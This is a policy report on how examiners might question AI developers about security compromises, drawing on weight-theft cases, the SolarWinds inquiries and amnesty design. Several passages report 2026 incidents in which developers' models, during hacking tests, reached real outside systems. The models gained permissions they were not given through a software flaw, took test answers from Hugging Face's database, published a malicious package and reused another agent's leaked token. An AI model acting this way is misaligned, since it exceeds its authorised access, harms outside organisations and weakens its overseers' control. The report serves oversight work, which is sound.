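The new question takes longer to answer, and Birch may wait weeks for its host. The question also leaves out the senators' "weight-adjacent assets". Training code and research notes need a separate count, because many more people use them every day and would make up most of a combined figure. Even a good count is an incomplete measure of security, since one person with access can be enough for a theft.

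### Questions for seven areas

The senators' letter is mostly about staff, but a questionnaire for AI developers should also cover machines, suppliers and models. The questions below all use the same date and 12-month period.

| Area | Model question | Record to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage and copying | Which storage systems held a complete copy of the weights, who ran each one, and how many new copies did people or programs make during the period? | Inventory of copies and log of transfers |
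| Insiders | For each group in the access count, what checks must people pass, how often do you repeat them, and how many people with access have not completed them? | List of checks completed, without names |
| Suppliers | Which outside companies' staff or software could reach weights, training code or customers' data, and when did you last review each one's access? | Latest review for each supplier |
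| Internal AI agents | Which sets of permissions do you give AI agents, and which of them let an agent both read confidential material and send data outside the company? | Permission settings |
| Test environments | In which environments could a model under test reach the internet or a system you do not own, and when did someone last check by trying? | Result of the latest attempt |
| Logging | Which of these do you log for people and for agents: reading weights, copying them, changing permissions, sending data out? How long do you keep each log, and who can delete it? | Log entries for a day the examiner chooses |
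| Incident response | When did you last rehearse a theft of weights, and how long did it take to find the account responsible, cut off its access and notify the authorities? | Report on the rehearsal |

The question on agents asks about sets of permissions because counting agents would mean little. A company may start thousands of agents with the same few sets of permissions and shut them down within hours.

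The case for asking about agents and test environments became much stronger in the summer of 2026. Senator Banks's letter to the Treasury Secretary, published in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), described how an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. OpenAI did not realise its own agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had inadvertently entered systems at three outside organisations. A company that logged only what its employees did could have given good answers about insiders and still missed both kinds of incident. An examiner could therefore add a rehearsal to the incident response question, giving the developer the time and target of an attack on another company and asking how quickly it can establish whether one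 of its own agents carried it out.

File access logs would also not show when an employee got restricted material by asking an internal model for it. Just Security recommends that laboratories log people's questions to such models and the models' answers. Those logs would contain some of the company's most sensitive research, so the examiner should ask who can read them as well as who can delete them.

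## Compiling known incidents and shared suppliers before asking

Before sending the questionnaire, the examiner should compile the developers' publicly known security incidents and list the suppliers that several of them use. Knowing the incidents helps the examiner draft the questions. In 2024 an examiner would have had little reason to ask whether a developer's own models had entered other companies' systems, but by September 2026 four developers had acknowledged that theirs had. The examiner can also check the answers against the known incidents. If a developer reports no incidents for a period in which it announced one, it has misread the question, searched carelessly or left something out, and the examiner should look harder at its other answers.

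Each entry needs the date, the developer, what the intruder reached, who noticed and when the incident became public. The examiner should record how long the incident went unnoticed separately from how long it then stayed secret, because the first depends mostly on monitoring and the second is mostly the developer's choice. A police investigation can be a good reason to delay disclosure.

A company may have many entries in the file because it detects incidents better or is more open about them, rather than because its security is worse, so the examiner shouldn't use the file to rank companies. The same caution applies to the attacks that brokers reported to the SEC.

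### What others have taken from developers

| Incident | What they reached | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023: an outside hacker | Staff discussions about the design of its technology | Not known | July 2024, about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Google, May 2022 to spring 2023: an employee | More than 2,000 pages about its AI computing systems | Google, in December 2023 | March 2024, when police arrested him |
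| OpenAI, November 2025: an intruder at its supplier Mixpanel | Names, email addresses and other account details of some customers | Mixpanel | 17 days after Mixpanel noticed |
| Google, reported in early 2026: copying of Gemini's answers | Answers to more than 100,000 prompts | Google | When Google described the campaign |

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, bases its account of OpenAI's 2023 breach on two anonymous sources. It reports that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign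 government.

The OpenAI breach became public through people who had worked there or knew about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent OpenAI's board a memo about security after the breach, alluded to it on a podcast after the company fired him. An examiner should look through interviews, lawsuits and memos by former employees as well as company announcements. The examiner should still check what former employees say, since they may have a grievance, and OpenAI disputes many of Aschenbrenner's later claims about its work.

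The insider case is better documented because it went to trial. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential documents to a personal account for about a year. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not mention model weights. According to the indictment, Google found the uploads after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in China as the head of a company there. The discovery came about 19 months after the first upload. Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* that the case became public on 6 March 2024.

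Entries like this one need updating. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and an official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a judge had thrown out part of the verdict. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that the judge overturned all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An examiner who compiled the file in spring 2026 and never updated it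 would still list the case as proven espionage. The case is still a clear example of an employee copying secrets for months unnoticed.

In the Mixpanel case, the intruder broke into Mixpanel's systems, not OpenAI's. Mixpanel analysed how people used OpenAI's website for business customers, so it held some of those customers' account details. The stolen data did not include their passwords, payment details or conversations with the models. If an examiner asked only about break-ins to a developer's own systems, the developer could truthfully leave out an incident like this.

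Large-scale copying of a model's answers for distillation differs from all of these because the copier uses the service much as a customer would. Meserole's written testimony (2026) to Congress explains that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and cites February 2026 publications in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each discussed the practice. eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google's Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* reports that Google considers the campaign against Gemini intellectual property theft and a violation of its terms of service.

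The figure of 100,000 prompts is hard to interpret because a large business customer might send that many for ordinary reasons. The developer has to judge the sender's intent. One developer could report ten copying campaigns and another none only because they define copying differently, so the examiner would need to ask each developer what pattern of use it counts as copying.

### Developers' own models in other organisations' systems

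Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Most of the incidents happened in tests by Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States.

| Developer and test | What the models reached | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test, July | Hugging Face's production systems, and four accounts at other services | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Mid-July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
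| Anthropic, Irregular's tests, from January | Systems of three organisations, and of others in a fourth incident | Anthropic | 30 July; September for the fourth |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | One website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's test | One organisation's systems | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's tests, May | Three companies' systems | Irregular told the developers it affected in late July | 18 September |
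| OpenAI and Anthropic, a British government test, July | Outside accounts and services | The testers, on 28 July | 4 August |

In the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test took them from the AI platform's production database. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. These statements can both be true, since OpenAI may have seen unusual activity without knowing that it had reached another company. To settle the order of events, an examiner would ask both companies when each had its first alert.

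OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The affected organisations had not noticed them. The most serious incident exposed a company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before getting into one company's application.

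The review was a serious effort, but it missed some runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had a model read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. When a developer answers that it has found nothing, an examiner needs to know which records it searched and which it left out.

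Anthropic also changed its description of the damage, adding in September that the model in the most serious incident had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The examiner should therefore keep a dated copy of every version of a company's account and ask the company about any differences.

The file should record whether a developer announced an incident or confirmed it to a journalist, because some coverage gives developers too much credit for openness. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* states that the companies disclosed every incident themselves and that no regulator caught any. The claim about regulators appears to be right, but Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI's. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting Google's incidents, and Osmonbekov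 (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, credits the news outlet The Information with the Meta story.

Public databases are a quick way to find incidents, but their summaries need checking. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta's model modified another company's systems. The summary is labelled "AI generated", and in its published comments at the time, Meta said only that the model had exploited a vulnerability. An examiner could ask Meta whether the model changed anything. The AI Incident Database also records the incident, under the title *Muse Spark 1.1*, after the Meta model, so an examiner who merged the two databases without checking for duplicates would count it twice.

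### Compromise of the developer and harm the developer caused

A developer suffers a compromise when someone gets into its systems or secrets without permission, and causes harm when its own employees, models or products get into someone else's. OpenAI's 2023 breach and the thefts by Ding were compromises. The Mixpanel theft was also a compromise because the data concerned OpenAI's customers, although the break-in was at a supplier. In the incidents during Irregular's tests, the developers harmed outside organisations. Anthropic stated that the tests ran on separate computers with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data.

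The Hugging Face incident was both. Before the models reached the internet, they exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a supplier's software for storing code packages, and gained permissions inside OpenAI's research environment that OpenAI had not given them. If a person had done the same, OpenAI would have called it an intrusion. News coverage focused on Hugging Face, so an examiner relying on headlines could miss what happened inside OpenAI first.

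Distillation through stolen accounts involves a compromise of those accounts, but a paying customer who distills a model in violation of the terms of service has not broken into anything. Asking about distillation in a separate question avoids an argument over what to call it.

Asking about both kinds of incident in one question would produce poor answers. A developer's lawyers could read "security incident" as a break-in at the developer and leave out everything its models did elsewhere. The staff who know the answers may also be different, since the security team watches for intruders while another team runs the tests. A clearer set of questions would be:

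> A. During the period, did any person, program or AI model, including your own, get into your systems without permission? Did anyone, without permission, obtain confidential information or customer data that another company held for you?
>
> B. During the period, did any of your staff, models or AI agents get into someone else's system without the owner's permission? Include models that a supplier or tester was running, and cases where the model treated the system as part of a test.
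>
> C. During the period, did you find anyone collecting your models' answers on a large scale to train another model? What pattern of use did you count as large-scale collection?
>
> If an incident fits more than one question, list it under each with the same reference number.

Developers disagree about how to describe what their models did, so Question B depends on whether the owner gave permission. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider its three incidents to be misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Anthropic concluded in September that its models' actions in similar tests had been misaligned. If the questionnaire asked for "incidents of misalignment", Google could report none of the three. Question B would cover the incidents at both companies, and the examiner could ask for explanations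 afterwards.

### Four developers and one testing company

The company Irregular tests unreleased models for several developers. In the relevant exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Developers often switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them.

The companies' statements link Irregular to four incidents at Anthropic, three at Google, one at OpenAI and one at Meta. They do not link it to the Hugging Face incident, which happened in OpenAI's own test environment. OpenAI (2026) also describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the July test, as separate. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could work like real attackers, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment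 and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction for Anthropic's model in that test.

| Who | Explanation of the incidents in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open; closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models |
| Anthropic, September | The same open access, but the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
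| OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment, and a fictional target that shared its name with a real website |
| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | The model took real websites for authorised targets |
| Irregular | Human error in choosing a name and setting up isolation, under time pressure |

Few dispute that models could reach the internet when they should not have. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted by Willison (2026), while Anthropic accepted part of the responsibility and listed checks that either company could have made. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a misunderstanding about the isolation settings. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards.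 An examiner would want the written instructions for each test, which should show who was responsible for blocking internet access.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about whether there was one fault or several. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and states that the developers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one began with a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Correcting the name would not have prevented the other two. Irregular's account focuses on the incident with the shared name, which may partly explain the disagreement. Anthropic's account is more detailed and points to open internet access as the shared fault.

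The companies also differ on how much the models contributed. Lahav said that the configuration was at fault and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. Anthropic agrees that isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But when it reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued to take offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. An examiner who relied only on the supplier's explanation would ask about network settings and neglect how the developer tests and monitors its models.

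Press accounts have confused who warned whom. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, and it dates all the incidents to May. According to Anthropic's timeline, its staff found its first three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Anthropic's known incidents also go back to January, not just to May. The warning therefore seems to have started with Anthropic's search and reached the other developers through Irregular.

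An examiner also cannot add up the developers' figures to find how many organisations were broken into. Excluding Anthropic's fourth incident, the developers reported eight break-ins at outside organisations: three by Anthropic's models, three by Google's, and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. But Irregular wrote that models from several customers had attacked the same real website, so some of the eight break-ins probably affected the same organisation. To get an accurate count, the examiner would need each developer to name the organisations in confidence.

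Irregular's account leaves out much of what an examiner would need. An outside expert quoted by The Record criticised the account for giving no dates and no way to verify the improvements. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but its post appears to predate Google's confirmation in September. The examiner could ask Irregular which customers it had told, and when.

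The public learned about Google seven weeks after the developers did. Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, so an examiner with a list of Irregular's clients could have sent them all the same question that day, without waiting for each company to decide whether to publish.

### Mapping shared suppliers

Such a list is simple to make if the examiner asks every developer which outside companies or products could reach its weights, unreleased models, training data or customers' data, and what kind of access each has. Developers should give both the supplier's registered name and the product's name, because one developer may know a company by its brand and another by its parent. The examiner then combines the answers into one table. No developer can do this alone because it does not see its competitors' contracts.

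The table below adds three invented developers to Alder and Birch, which appeared in the access question. W means the supplier can reach model weights, M means it runs unreleased models in tests, T means it can reach training data, and C means it can reach customers' data. Each cell shows only the most sensitive access.

| Supplier | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Hazel | Developers one failure could reach | Developers whose weights it could reach |
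|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | – | W | W | – | W | 3 | 3 |
| Testing company | M | M | – | M | M | 4 | 0 |
| Data-labelling company | T | – | T | T | – | 3 | 0 |
| Login provider | W | – | – | C | – | 2 | 1 |

The testing company, Irregular, works with the most developers, but the cloud host could expose the weights of three of them, so an examiner worried about theft would start with the host. Irregular runs powerful models with safeguards off, so its mistakes can harm organisations that have no connection with any of the developers. It would have looked like a minor risk on a map that recorded only access to secrets.

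The totals can also be too low. Suppose the testing company rents its computers from the same cloud host. A failure at the host could then affect all five developers instead of three, because it could reach Alder and Elm through their tests even though neither is the host's customer. The examiner can find such links by asking the most important suppliers who their own suppliers are. Following every chain would be impractical, so it makes sense to trace only suppliers whose failure could affect at least two developers or any model weights.

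The totals describe the worst case, since a failure may affect only some clients, or only some of the work done for them. Irregular reported that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. An examiner can use the map to see whom to question after a failure, but needs their answers to establish who was affected.

The map of shared suppliers should include software as well as service companies. Other developers that used Artifactory may have had the same flaw that OpenAI's models found in it. The SolarWinds compromise similarly reached many organisations through one product. The map should also include government testers. The UK institute ran OpenAI's and another developer's models in the same evaluation, and OpenAI reported that its model had reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view.

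One advantage of sharing a supplier is that when a testing company corrects a mistake, all its clients benefit at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. Few companies have the skills to test frontier models, so telling developers to use different testers could send some of them to weaker ones. The examiner would do better to use the map to decide which suppliers need closer examination, and to ask what each contract requires when a fault at one client may affect the others. In July 2026 the warning passed from Anthropic through Irregular to OpenAI in two days, which is quick, but it depended on Anthropic having searched its records.

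### What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers

The Forum's six members can already warn each other directly under their information-sharing agreement. Meserole says the agreement is meant for vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models and agents, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyber risks. All four developers whose models entered outside systems during Irregular's tests are members, so the agreement gave them a way to warn one another in July.

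It is not public whether the firms used the Forum's agreement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about the incidents describe contacts with Irregular and do not mention the Forum. A supplier's network setting or a theft of staff messages might not seem specific enough to frontier AI to fall under the agreement. xAI, the small laboratories, the testing companies and most other suppliers are outside the Forum, so a supplier such as Irregular would have to warn its clients one by one.

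Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on when information they voluntarily give to agencies could become public. Uncertainty about either could lead a company's lawyers to advise it to share less. He also wants companies to focus on sharing the most important information so that it doesn't get lost among the rest. That is sensible for a warning system, but it means the Forum's channel will not be a complete record of incidents, so an examiner should not accept a company's membership as a substitute for answers.

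The examiner can still use the channel as a source. In the questionnaire, the examiner could ask each member for the date and general subject of every warning it sent or received during the period, without the technical details. If one developer lists a warning about a shared supplier and another has no record of receiving it, the examiner can ask whether the message failed to arrive or nobody acted on it.

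## Asking about past compromises and weighing the answers

The simplest way to learn about a prior compromise is to ask the firm, and the SEC did this on a large scale after the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network. The *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2021) describes how Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion updates, which about 18,000 customers installed from March 2020 onwards. The attackers went on to exploit at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among these customers. The attack became public in December 2020.

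### The SEC's request

In June 2021 the SEC's enforcement staff sent letters by encrypted email to companies, funds and investment advisers it believed the attack might have affected. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) reported that some recipients first took the letters for spam or phishing. Most recipients had a week to say whether they would answer and another week to do so. The SEC (2021) said in its FAQ that the request was voluntary, that it expected to grant a two-week extension routinely, and that every firm should reply on the same spreadsheet.

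The SEC first asked firms which versions of Orion they had installed. It named three compromised versions, and firms that had installed none of them could stop there. The rest had to describe any unauthorised activity and what they had done about it. Under Request 5, they also had to list "other compromises" since October 2019, whether or not these were related to SolarWinds.

The SEC defined an "other compromise" as unauthorised access by outsiders lasting more than 24 consecutive hours. It set no materiality threshold, so a firm had to include a break-in even if it would not have mattered to investors. Misconduct by employees did not count, nor did denial-of-service attacks, which only make a system unavailable.

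The branching depended on whether a firm had one of the three versions, a question that is hard to misread. The law firm Skadden suggested that the SEC might have obtained SolarWinds' customer lists, in which case it could also have caught some false answers. But because of the branching, a firm that had never installed a compromised version had nothing to list under Request 5, even if criminals had broken into it repeatedly, so the answers could not show how common break-ins were among companies generally.

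To encourage replies, the SEC's staff offered a limited amnesty. If a company answered, they would not recommend enforcement action against it or its officers, directors and employees for failing to disclose the SolarWinds compromise to investors or for related failures of internal accounting controls. The company had to correct any such disclosure failure before replying. The amnesty did not cover insider trading or selective disclosure to favoured investors. Charfoos, Herzinger and Coogan (2021), in *SEC Reportedly Opens Investigation and Offers Possible Amnesty for SolarWinds Victims*, added that companies that had known of the breach before September 2020 were not eligible, and that eligible companies that declined to take part risked heavier penalties.

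The amnesty did not cover the other compromises. The SEC would consider those case by case, even if the firm had already fixed the problem. But a firm with a compromised version had to answer Request 5 to qualify for the amnesty, so firms with the most serious undisclosed compromises had the least reason to answer. For example, a company with a harmless SolarWinds infection and a serious, undisclosed ransomware attack had little to gain from the amnesty and a lot to lose by meeting its conditions.

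### How companies and their lawyers reacted

The Reuters article *Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America* (Bing, Prentice and Menn, 2021) reported that the letters went to hundreds of companies and that dozens of executives feared their answers would expose them to liability. A consultant to dozens of the recipients told Reuters that companies did not know how the SEC would use the information, and that most had suffered unreported breaches in the period. An SEC official said the aim was to find other breaches relevant to the SolarWinds attack. In August the SEC wrote again to companies that had not replied, so a fair number had stayed silent despite the offer of amnesty. The SEC appears never to have published how many companies answered or what they reported.

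Some recipients that did answer may have listed only their more important incidents. *The SEC's SolarWinds Enforcement Sweep* (Mejia and Day, 2021), by two lawyers at Perkins Coie, advised recipients to respond to Request 5, partly because leaving it blank might void the amnesty. But it also suggested that a company with dozens of routine incidents could list only those important enough to disclose to investors. The SEC's FAQ, dated the next day, confirmed that the request had no such limit. Perkins Coie's *The SEC's SolarWinds Enforcement FAQs* (2021) passed this on to clients but left the earlier advice unchanged.

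The advice was practical, because few companies could reconstruct nearly 21 months of minor incidents in a week or two. It also means that the SEC might have received reports of 30 incidents from one company and none from another with the same history. The SEC had written a clear definition and then clarified it, but that was not enough to make the answers comparable. An examiner can reduce the problem by letting firms group similar small incidents into one entry with a count and requiring each firm to state any limit it applied.

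### The penalties of October 2024

In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that the SolarWinds attackers had broken into. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, by the blogger Dissent (2024), reproduces the announcement, and the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2024) covers the four orders in detail.

| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC |
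|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Break-ins were a hypothetical risk | Intruders had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | The intruder had read a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | A generic description of the risk | Two of its servers had the infected software, and it knew of the intrusion |
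| Mimecast | $990,000 | The intruder had taken some code and accessed some encrypted login details | The login details belonged to about 31,000 customers, and the code was most of what ran three functions important to security |

The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC penalised them for what they had told investors, not for what they had told its staff, and credited all four with cooperating. The announcement does not mention the amnesty, so it is unclear whether these companies had declined it, failed one of its conditions or were never offered it. The penalties are therefore weak evidence that candour with the SEC was dangerous, though a lawyer advising a client on the next voluntary request would probably still mention them.

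SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the settlements. They argued that the agency should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime and that the omitted details were not material to investors. They pointed out that Mimecast had made three filings about the attack, including a three-page incident report, before the SEC's rules on reporting such incidents took effect. The SEC had a reasonable case against Mimecast, because a customer would want to know that the intruder had reached the login details of most customers. But the settlements gave companies a poor incentive to disclose, because Mimecast, which had disclosed a great deal, paid only $5,000 less than Check Point, which had described the risk in general terms.

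In November 2025 the SEC dropped the case it had brought against SolarWinds itself in 2023, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. A company deciding in 2021 how much to reveal could not have predicted the penalties or the dismissal.

The Unisys order is the most useful of the four for drafting questions. Unisys' security staff knew of the 2020 and 2021 intrusions but did not tell the people responsible for its public disclosures until a year after discovering them. An executive who signed a questionnaire during that year could have honestly answered "no" and been wrong. The company also knew it could not establish everything the intruder had done, because some of the evidence no longer existed. An examiner should therefore ask when senior managers learned of each incident and what the investigation failed to establish. The Avaya and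 Mimecast orders show why the examiner should also ask for numbers. A developer could truthfully say that an intruder had copied "a limited number of files" even if one of those files contained its best model.

### Offering a limited amnesty to AI developers

The SEC's experience suggests that an amnesty should cover everything the question covers. If an examiner asks about all compromises since 2023, a developer should not have to work out which ones are safe to list. The amnesty could cover failures to report an incident earlier and the security failings behind it, provided the developer describes the incident fully and fixes the cause by an agreed date. It should not cover false answers, because a developer could then gain by lying and confessing only if caught.

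The promise protects a developer only to the extent that whoever makes it has authority over enforcement. The SEC's enforcement staff promised not to recommend action, but the commissioners decide whether to bring a case. In New York, the Attorney General brings penalty cases under the RAISE Act, so the new AI office could not protect a developer unless she agreed in writing. Auditors hired under the White House accord have no penalties to waive. No examiner can stop customers or investors from suing over what the answers reveal, which is one reason developers will care about who can read them.

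An amnesty also gives up the chance to punish negligence. An agency that oversees thousands of firms can forgive some and punish others later, but an examiner that returns to the same five or six developers every year would teach them to expect forgiveness each time. Limiting the offer to the first round, and to incidents that began before the examiner announced it, would lead developers to disclose old incidents without excusing new ones.

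### New York's narrower inquiry

New York's financial regulator, DFS, asked about the same attack and got more usable answers. On 18 December 2020, five days after the news broke, it told the companies it regulates to notify it if they had used an infected version of Orion. The department's cybersecurity regulation already required them to report unauthorised access. DFS then interviewed the affected companies and published its findings in April 2021, two months before the SEC sent its first letters.

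The report contains several totals that are easy to mix up:

| Number of firms | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| Almost 100 | Companies DFS followed up with |
| 88 | Companies it interviewed that were running a corrupted version of Orion on 13 December 2020 |
| 36 | Those of the 88 whose version contained Sunburst, the malicious code found first |
| 52 | Those of the 88 that had only a second weakness, Supernova |
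| 34 | Those of the 36 that removed Sunburst within three days |

DFS's headline figure is that 94% of the affected companies removed the vulnerability within three days by disconnecting or patching Orion. This fits the 36 companies with Sunburst, since a footnote identifies two that took until 19 December, and 34 out of 36 is 94%. It does not describe all 88 companies or the nearly 100 that DFS contacted. The 52 companies with only Supernova had a different timetable because SolarWinds did not announce that weakness until 24 December. By then 47 of them had already dealt with it, mostly as a precaution after the earlier news.

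None of the companies reported that the attackers had actively exploited its network. This is fairly credible, because all 88 had checked their systems and logs for known signs of the intruders, and other reports also indicated that the attackers had not gone after financial firms. But DFS relied on the companies' own searches, and the intruders were very stealthy and could have entered as early as March. A company that kept its logs for 90 days could search back only to mid-September, and DFS did not publish how far back the companies' logs went.

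The three-day figure is easier to trust, but it measures only how fast companies acted once SolarWinds had told them what to look for. By then, the code had been in their networks for months. Only "several organizations", in DFS's words, appear to have detected any part of the campaign before 13 December, although it had reached thousands.

Some companies avoided Sunburst through neglect. Of the 52 with only Supernova, 16 had not updated Orion since 2019 or earlier, so they never installed the malicious update but still had other weaknesses. The 36 with Sunburst installed the malicious update, then skipped two later updates, either of which would have removed it. If DFS had asked only whether a company had Sunburst, the 16 would have looked safer than the 36.

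DFS probably got clearer answers than the SEC because it asked about one product with known signs of intrusion, and because the companies had a duty to respond. An examiner of AI developers can use the same approach for any known incident. After the flaw in the Artifactory software came to light in July 2026, for example, it could have asked every developer which version it ran, on what dates, and what it found when it searched. A "no" to a specific question is more informative than a "no" to a general one, because the firm knows what to look for. The examiner still needs to ask the general question, since specific questions can cover only attacks that someone has discovered.

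### Khanna's letters to five developers

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Silicon Valley congressman and senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper, reports that he asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences against such theft. He argued that theft by China could erase the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity.

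The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published a reply since. Khanna had no power to compel a reply because his party was in the minority.

He asked about past events, which the senators had not done in April, so his request fills the largest gap in theirs. But asking for "all known attempts" would produce figures that are almost impossible to compare. A large company's network receives automated probes all day, and one developer might count each of them while another counted only intruders who came close to the weights. The company also has to decide whether the actor was hostile, which it may never find out. The word "known" excludes suspicions and anything the company failed to notice. Because the request concerns weights, OpenAI could also leave out its 2023 breach, in which the hacker read staff discussions about the company's technology.

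### A compromise question for AI developers

The SEC's definition is a good starting point, but its 24-hour minimum does not suit model weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so the minimum would exclude the theft an examiner worries about most. The threshold should depend on what the intruder could reach, and duration should be a second test for the remaining cases. The SEC also left out insiders, who are too important to omit here.

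The question below is a fuller version of the earlier Question A, on compromises of the developer itself.

> Report every event of the following kinds that began, continued or came to your attention between 1 January 2023 and 30 September 2026, however minor you consider it: (A) someone outside your company got into a system you own or rent without permission, and either could reach sensitive material (model weights, training code, unpublished research or customers' data) or kept the access for more than 24 hours; (B) an employee, contractor or supplier copied or passed on sensitive material without permission; (C) an AI model or agent, including your own, gained unauthorised access or permissions inside your systems; (D) another company lost control of sensitive material it held for you. You may group similar events in one entry if you give their number. Leave out attempts that you blocked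 before anyone got in, and attacks that only made a service unavailable. For each entry, state whether the event is confirmed (records show that it happened) or suspected (you had reason to investigate and could not rule it out); the dates on which it began, was first noticed by anyone, and ended; the dates on which your head of security and your chief executive learned of it; who noticed it (your monitoring, an employee, a supplier, another developer, an authority, a journalist or the intruder); what the intruder could reach and what the intruder took, in numbers and as a share of the total; and anything you could not establish, and why. For each kind of event with no entry, state whether you (1) searched records covering the whole period and found none, (2) searched records covering only part of the period (give the dates), or (3) have not searched. For each system that held model weights,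 give the earliest date from which you have complete access logs, the date on which someone last searched them for intruders, and the date and result of your latest test of whether your monitoring notices unauthorised copying. Attach your incident register and the settings that determine how long you keep logs.

The period is longer than the 12 months that suit most of the questionnaire, because developers can take a long time to notice a compromise. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads about 19 months after the first one. Starting in January 2023 also covers the publicly known cases at OpenAI and Google, so the examiner can check whether those two developers report them. But the older answers will be less complete, because staff leave and records disappear.

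The questionnaire needs a separate category for suspected compromises because companies differ in how much proof they require before calling something a breach. Without that category, a developer that investigates thoroughly but reaches no firm conclusion could report nothing. Including only suspicions that the developer had reason to investigate excludes vague worries. The examiner should report confirmed and suspected compromises separately, or a cautious developer will seem to have had more compromises than one that dismisses its suspicions.

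The question gives a developer with nothing to report more than one option, because a bare "no" could come from a company that searched four years of logs or from one that never looked. A company that never looked has to choose answer 3, and its head of security has to sign that answer.

### What a "no" is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer suffered a serious compromise during the period. If it did, there is a 50% chance that it noticed, and if it noticed, an 80% chance that it says so. These numbers are invented, since nobody has good figures for AI developers.

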